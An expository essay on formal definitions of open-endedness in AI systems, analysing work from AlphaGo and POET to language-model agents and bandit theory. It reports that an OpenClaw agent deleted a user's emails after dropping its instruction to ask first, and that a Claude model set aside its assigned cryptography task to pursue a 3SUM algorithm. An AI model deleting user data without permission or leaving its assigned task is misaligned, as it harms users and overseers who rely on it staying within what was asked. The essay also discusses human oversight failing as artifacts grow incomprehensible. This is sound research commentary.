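In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the artifacts are the successive policies, or ways of choosing moves, that it produces as it trains. Hughes and colleagues call these policies novel because they include winning moves that human professionals would rarely play, and learnable because people who study AlphaGo's play improve their results against it. Even so, AlphaGo keeps producing new policies that beat people who have studied the old ones.

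This evidence is about winning, but the formulas measure how well an observer predicts. A player who expects to lose to every future version will predict her own results almost perfectly, so she finds no novelty. To find any, she would have to predict something else, such as the moves. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, will never seem novel to an oracle that already knows the best strategy and predicts how each version will fare against it. They say an average player finds the program novel earlier in training than an expert does, but at some point can no longer learn from its strange style. They add that an open-ended system need not explore everything. Researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

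AdA's artifacts are snapshots of the agent during training, and the observer tries to predict what the agent will be able to do next. An automatic curriculum picks the tasks the agent can learn most from, out of a pool of 25 billion variants in its 3D world. Hughes and colleagues find novelty in the agent's growing range of skills and learnability in the order it acquires them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which reports the experiments, supports the claim about order by showing that the curriculum favoured simple tasks at first and more complex ones as the agent improved.

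The 2023 paper also contains the evidence for a limit. Performance gains had slowed, but not stopped, for agents of every size by the end of training. Larger agents and agents with longer memories did better. Hughes and colleagues base their one-month horizon for AdA on these results, and infer that with ten times as much computation it would almost certainly not be open-ended. A richer world and a more capable agent would extend the horizon. But test scores measure performance rather than novelty, and an agent can improve predictably, or change in surprising ways while its average score stays flat.

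POET trains a population of agents, each paired with an environment that changes by random mutation. It occasionally moves agents between environments, and some eventually solve terrains that agents trained directly on them cannot. Hughes and colleagues attribute POET's novelty to the mutations and its learnability to their small size, which makes an environment's ancestors a good guide to its present features. A random walk has both properties for the same reasons, because its steps are unpredictable and small, so recent positions are a good guide to the next one but a poor guide to much later ones. Unlike a random walk, POET selects environments that challenge its agents, but the formulas have no term for selection.

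Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing novelty once its agents can solve every terrain it can describe. *Enhanced POET* (2020) had already compared the original algorithm with a version that can describe a far wider range of terrains, using a count called ANNECS. According to *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022), an environment adds to the count if it is neither too easy nor too hard and some agent eventually solves it. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's count rose almost linearly until the experiments ended, slowing slightly after 30,000 iterations. This is good evidence that a limited space of environments stops innovation early, but it does not show whether a human observer would have found the later environments harder to predict.

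### Foundation models

Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, such as those behind chatbots, are the negative example. Hughes and colleagues argue that they are not open-ended for any observer who can model their training data. That data is typically a fixed set, and its distribution must be learnable, because the model learned it. An observer who learns it too will eventually have no reducible uncertainty left, like someone who has watched the noisy television for long enough. People cannot hold that much data in their heads, so Hughes and colleagues accept that a model may still look open-ended to human observers in a broad enough domain.

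The comparison with the television holds if the model's outputs are independent draws from one distribution, since every later draw is then equally hard to predict. It fails when each output depends on earlier ones. The random walk follows a fixed rule that the observer may know completely, yet the observer's prediction losses still rise forever. Under the formulas, a system can therefore remain novel to an observer who has no reducible uncertainty left.

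Counting only reducible uncertainty would deal with the random walk, but knowing that a system's dataset is fixed would still not determine whether the system is open-ended to an observer with limited computing power. Finzi and colleagues argue that computation alone can create information that is new to such observers. AlphaZero reached superhuman play without human games, using only the rules and a learning algorithm that is simple to describe. Mathematicians likewise derive new knowledge from axioms they already have. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out every consequence at once, but a limited observer who knows all the axioms can still have theorems to learn.

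Hughes and colleagues name two exceptions. Developers periodically retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions with people and the world, so the data is not really fixed. A model's output also depends on its context, the text it is currently working from. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model might use its context to recombine ideas in an open-ended way, given some external measure of validity.

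### The mathematics of October 2026

In mathematics, proof checkers provide such a measure by verifying every step of a formal proof. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues cited planning tasks as a narrow area in which foundation models failed to produce novel, correct solutions, but that evidence no longer reflects what models can do in narrow domains.

Hughes and colleagues made an exception for context, and a session in which a model builds at length on its own earlier output is close to what they had in mind. In one such session, an Anthropic employee asked an internal model, a Claude model, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. Instead, over 16 million output tokens and without human input, it developed an algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n², and for decades nobody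 had reduced the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) uses Claude's algorithm to reduce it to 1.9992. The result refutes a hypothesis on which researchers had based many claims that other problems are hard.

The proof surprised experts. Many regarded its central problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. People could also learn from the proof. The two researchers simplified and strengthened the algorithm, turned it into a data structure, and used that to refute three further conjectures in part of their range. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month. Claude then verified the main results in Lean, a proof checker.

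Hughes and colleagues present their definition as a formal version of Lisa Soros's remark that an open-ended system surprises its observers in ways that make sense in retrospect. The 3SUM proof fits this remark well, but the learnability formula also requires that studying the proof improve a reader's predictions of later ones.

A single proof is also only one artifact, and the formulas apply to a sequence. OpenAI published many more proofs that month, with solutions or partial results for 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Of OpenAI's 719 manuscripts, 300 (about 42%) came with a Lean proof of their main result, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge. This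 is strong evidence that an AI system can produce new and correct mathematics in quantity. But hundreds of results published on one day have no obvious order as a sequence. Learning from them may also be slow, since mathematicians will need years to make sense of them, according to Signal Desk. If new proofs arrive faster than people can absorb the old ones, a longer history may not help human observers, even if another AI system learns from every paper.

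To test the conditions, an experimenter could order the proofs by when the model found them, then give the first 50 to some mathematicians and the first 100 to others. Both groups would forecast the later proofs, perhaps by estimating which conjectures turn out to be true or which methods the proofs use. If the sequence is learnable, the mathematicians who have read more should forecast better. If it is novel, each group should keep finding later proofs that are harder to forecast than any before. Even if both predictions held for all 372 problems, they could fail on the next proof the model produced.

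## How the definition has been applied and changed since 2024

In ad hoc teamwork, an AI agent must cooperate with partners it has never met. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) present a training method for this problem and argue in an appendix that it meets both conditions of the 2024 definition. ROTATE alternates between two steps. It first trains a new teammate that the agent works badly with but another partner could work well with. The agent then practises with all the teammates produced so far.

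Wang and colleagues measure failure by "cooperative regret", the score a teammate could reach with its best partner minus the score it reaches with the agent. If a cook could deliver eight dishes with its best partner but delivers five with the agent, the regret is three dishes. They tested the method on a foraging game and five kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked. With unfamiliar teammates, the agent beat agents trained by six other methods on five of the six tasks.

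### Does ROTATE meet the two conditions?

In the appendix, the artifacts are the teammates and the observer is the agent. The loss ℓ(t,T) is the agent's regret with teammate T after t rounds of training.

Wang and colleagues say that novelty holds by construction, because ROTATE trains each new teammate to maximize the agent's regret. But ROTATE trains teammate 6 against the agent as it is after round 5, whereas novelty at t = 3 requires the agent from round 3 to do worse with teammate 6, or a later one, than with teammate 5. Teammate 6 may exploit a habit that the agent acquired only in round 5, so the round 3 agent might work well with it. In most tasks, the highest regret in each round also fell over time. This doesn't refute novelty, because the agent was improving meanwhile, but it doesn't support it either.

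As evidence of learnability, the ROTATE paper reports that the agent's average score with a separate set of test teammates rose during training. But the test teammates are not the later teammates that ROTATE produced, and an average can rise while the agent gets worse with one partner. In the foraging game, two of the 30 teammates ended up standing idle and scored nothing with any partner in the tests. If nobody can score with an idle teammate, the agent's regret is zero from the start and cannot fall, so that set of teammates fails the strict condition.

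A direct test would be to save the agent after every round and pair each saved copy with every later teammate, which would produce a grid of losses like the made-up one used earlier to illustrate the definition. Without this test, the claim that ROTATE is open-ended is plausible for the rounds it ran but unproven.

### A language model as outside observer

Hughes and colleagues suggested that large language models could judge novelty and learnability in place of people. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes an experiment close to this idea. Twenty agents, each controlled by a DeepSeek language model, start on a 50-by-50 grid. They must find food, can reproduce, and die after at most 100 time steps. The artifacts are notes the agents write, which other agents can read, revise or destroy after the writer's death.

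The observer, called the AI Anthropologist, consists of Claude models that read the records afterwards and cannot influence the agents. It scores each new note's novelty from 0 to 5, compared with all earlier notes, and traces which notes built on which.

The experimenters ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. In the standard version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average and produced 5.3 notes per agent. When the instructions urged creativity, agents wrote 9.6 notes each but neglected to look for food, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average. When agents could write notes but not read them, populations lasted longest, at 2,251 steps, but produced only 3.3 notes per agent and shared less. In one run of the standard version, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects and then to a formal protocol for sharing energy.

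These results are good evidence that readable notes let a culture accumulate, but weaker evidence about the 2024 conditions, because the Anthropologist never predicts anything. It scores each note in light of all the notes before it, so its knowledge keeps growing, whereas the novelty condition holds the observer's knowledge fixed while comparing future artifacts. The Anthropologist counts the first bulletin board in a run as novel, although a language model trained on human writing could easily have predicted one. The family tree of notes suggests that earlier notes would help an observer predict later ones, but a test of learnability would have to measure this, for instance by comparing forecasts from copies of the model that had read different numbers of notes.

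### Human understanding and safety

Hughes and colleagues argue that an AI system may be unsafe if its artifacts become too complex for the people overseeing it to understand even partly, because nobody can then give it informed direction. They add that the system would stop being open-ended for humans, since humans could no longer learn from it. They therefore want designers to build systems that explain their discoveries or teach their observers.

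The point about humans follows from the definition, but it offers little protection, because the system can continue after people can no longer follow it and may still be open-ended for another AI system. Learnability doesn't guarantee oversight either. A chemist might get steadily better at predicting the structure of the next molecule a system designs and still be unable to tell whether it is toxic.

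Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the conference version of their 2025 paper, begin with novelty instead. They give every artifact A a harm h(A), and define its estimated risk at time t as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where M_t is what the observer has learned by then. An artifact is acceptably safe if its risk is at most some threshold ε. A safety judgment fails to carry over when one future artifact is below the threshold and a later one is above it. In their example, a system makes a series of scientific discoveries, most of them harmless, and then one that enables a dangerous biological agent.

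Novelty alone does not produce this failure, because the condition does not include harm. A system that composes ever stranger chess problems could surprise people forever without hurting anyone, while a factory that releases the same poison every day is predictable but dangerous. The formula also misses the most worrying case, in which the observer estimates a low risk for an artifact that turns out to be harmful. It calculates both risks from what she knows at time t, so it covers only later artifacts that she can already see are too risky.

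An artifact with a higher expected loss does not always have a lower expected probability under the observer's model, although Sheth and colleagues assume it does when they move from novelty to low probability. Suppose one artifact has two equally likely forms. The observer gives the actual form a probability of 0.5 and loses 1 bit. A later artifact takes a standard form three times in four, and otherwise one of 64 equally likely rare forms. The rare forms raise the observer's expected loss to 2.3 bits, but the average probability the observer gives to the actual form also rises, to 0.56.

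Sheth and colleagues concede that misalignment is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it also requires some account of human values. Their main real-world example doesn't depend on novelty either. An agent running on the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails after its working memory filled up and it dropped an instruction to ask first. Their argument still supports the more modest claim that approval of past artifacts covers only later ones that resemble them. That is enough to justify their recommendation to keep testing a system for as long as it runs.

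### Structure and future progress

The random walk qualifies as open-ended because the 2024 formulas do not distinguish structure from chance. Finzi and colleagues separate the two for an observer with limited computing time. Among the models the observer can run in that time, they choose the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the model and the bits needed to correct its predictions. The length of the model measures the structure the observer can extract, which they call epiplexity, and the number of correction bits measures what looks random to that observer.

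For a random walk, the best model is a short program that adds a coin toss to the last position. The program stays the same length however long the walk continues, while the corrections grow by one bit per step. One could therefore exclude the walk by requiring the structure to keep growing, but this would add a condition to Finzi and colleagues' measure, which describes data and does not define open-endedness.

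In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) consider a system that must decide what to study next. The system can calculate its compression progress, Schmidhuber's older measure of interest, only after it has done the learning, so they want a way to forecast future progress.

They consider a learner that tries ever more complex models of a fixed body of data. Usually an extra bit in the model saves only one bit elsewhere, which is no better than memorizing. A breakthrough is a model that saves more than it costs. Suppose the last breakthrough needed a model of m bits, and the learner has since tried models of up to t bits without another. The chance of any further breakthrough is then roughly

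2^−(t − m)

apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. Ten more bits of fruitless search cut the chance about a thousandfold. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter.

The result depends on what kind of data the world tends to produce. It holds if short strings are more likely than long ones, or if strings with short programs are more likely. The second assumption implies more further progress than the first, about 2,500 times as much if the best description so far is 100 bits longer than the largest model tried. Under a third assumption, that strings are more likely if programs can produce them quickly, there is almost no chance of a further breakthrough.

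In this theory, a few bits of model complexity can stand for more computing time than any real machine could supply. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also tested three simple kinds of computation:

- 2-tag systems, which repeatedly rewrite a string of symbols (about 120 million programs).
- Rule 110, a row of cells that each update according to their neighbours (about 34 million).
- Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven (about 2.3 billion).

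Each program ran for at most 100,000 steps. In all three settings, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress was still to come on average.

The outputs of such tiny programs are very different from science or evolution. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a long history of discoveries to be a better guide in richly structured fields such as biology. Their learner also spends more computation on the same data, whereas the observer in the 2024 definition sees more artifacts. Still, the result gives an observer a reason to favour a system from which she has recently learned something.

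### Information that improves performance

Zhu and Van Roy propose measuring the information an agent needs to earn a given reward, because output can be novel and learnable without improving performance.

Their setting is the bandit, a standard model of repeated choice that takes its name from slot machines. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a partly random reward. The average reward r̄_θ(A) of an action A depends on facts about the environment, θ, that the agent does not know at first. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is

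B_ρ = inf { I(θ; A) : E[r̄_θ(A)] ≥ ρ }

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the environment θ and the action A, or how much the choice of action reveals about the environment. The bit-equivalent is the lowest mutual information (inf) among all ways of choosing an action that earn at least ρ on average.

Suppose one of eight machines always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. An agent that picks at random earns 1/8 on average and needs no information. To earn 1 every time, it needs 3 bits of information to identify the machine that pays.

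An agent π then has an average bit-equivalent over its first T steps:

B̄_T(π) = (1/T) Σ B_{E[R_{t+1}]}, summed from t = 0 to T − 1

where R_{t+1} is the reward for the action at step t. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. The definition has no observer, but it isn't free of a point of view, because the calculation starts from the designer's beliefs about θ.

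Classical bandits fail this test, in some cases because they contain too little useful information. With eight machines, the bit-equivalent cannot exceed 3 bits. If the machines pay fixed amounts without noise, a single pull may reveal a number with infinitely many digits, but almost none of that information helps the agent choose a machine.

Even infinitely many machines are not enough if their average payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution. After T steps the agent has tried at most T machines, and choosing among them takes at most log₂ T bits, or about 20 bits after a million steps. This limit holds even if payoffs are unbounded.

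In other classical bandits, the agent learns too slowly. If the reward is a noisy weighted sum of a fixed number of features, new observations mostly refine old estimates, so total information grows only with the logarithm of T. If the reward is an unknown function of the kind usually assumed in Gaussian process bandits, its finer details matter less and less, so total information also grows more slowly than T.

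### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy construct a bandit that passes, which can be pictured as an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. The agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. An agent that knows nothing about the individual switches does best by leaving them all off, which earns zero on average.

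About 16% of the switches have positive values. An agent that knew the first m values would turn on only the positive ones among them, and each known switch would add

E[max(θ_i, 0)] = φ(1) − (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 0.083

to its expected reward, where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. A yes-or-no choice with a 16% chance of yes carries 0.63 bits, so the agent needs at most 0.63m bits for an expected reward of 0.083m. Zhu and Van Roy also prove a lower bound of about 2.9 bits per unit of reward.

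| Switches known | Expected reward | Bits needed, at least | Bits needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| 120 | 10 | 29 | 76 |
| 1,200 | 100 | 288 | 757 |

The last column is only an upper limit because the agent can be more selective. If it turns on only switches worth more than 1, it needs about 5 bits per unit of reward instead of 7.6, but it must draw on 32 switches per unit instead of 12.

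Higher rewards always require more information, but the agent must also gather it at the right pace. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, randomly guesses hidden values that fit the evidence so far, then acts as if the guess were true. Here, infinitely many untried switches look worthwhile under every guess. If the designer restricts the agent to the first M switches and keeps raising M, the agent's expected reward falls without limit, because the untried switches it turns on lose 1 unit each on average. If M stays fixed, the agent can never use more than M bits.

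Zhu and Van Roy let the limit grow with experience. Their agent works in stages, each twice as long as the one before, and considers a number of switches proportional to the stage's length. Its total reward grows with the square of the time T, so its average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to T. They prove that no agent can achieve faster growth.

The insatiable bandit is an odd model of discovery, because learning about the first 999 switches doesn't help the agent predict the next. If the artifacts are the switches' values, revealed one at a time to an observer who knows the distribution, they are neither novel nor learnable. The random walk is both, although watching it doesn't make anyone better at anything. A process can therefore be open-ended under either definition without being open-ended under the other.

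The bit-equivalent also does not reflect the size of an improvement. In a variant with bounded rewards, the agent either succeeds or fails, and its chance of success rises with the sum of the values it has turned on. The proven minimum information rises by 2 bits whenever the chance of failure halves, whether from one in four to one in eight or from one in a million to one in two million. This variant is open-ended too, even though its later improvements would be too small to notice.

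### Could the observer's loss express usefulness?

One reply to Zhu and Van Roy is that the 2024 definition already lets the observer choose a loss that counts only useful features. For example, someone watching a Go program might score only her errors in predicting its playing strength. But if the program's rating followed a random walk, she would find it novel and learnable even though it got no better on average.

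Regret, the loss in ROTATE, comes closer. If the agent's regret with every later teammate falls as it trains, the agent is getting better at cooperating. But regret measures how well the agent acts, whereas the 2024 loss compares a prediction with an artifact, so using regret changes the definition. Regret also works only for observers that do something with the artifacts, and it measures their improvement rather than the system's. Someone must still decide in advance what counts as useful, just as Zhu and Van Roy do when they specify a reward.

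Zhu and Van Roy's definition covers only bandits, where an action affects the immediate reward and what the agent learns but never changes the environment. Evolution and mathematics don't fit this setting, because earlier results change what is possible later. Trees changed what later animals could do, and a proved theorem can be used in the next proof. Zhu and Van Roy say the next step is to cover environments whose states change. Until someone extends the definition to them, nobody can use the bit-equivalent to decide whether POET, a mathematical research program or life on Earth is open-ended.
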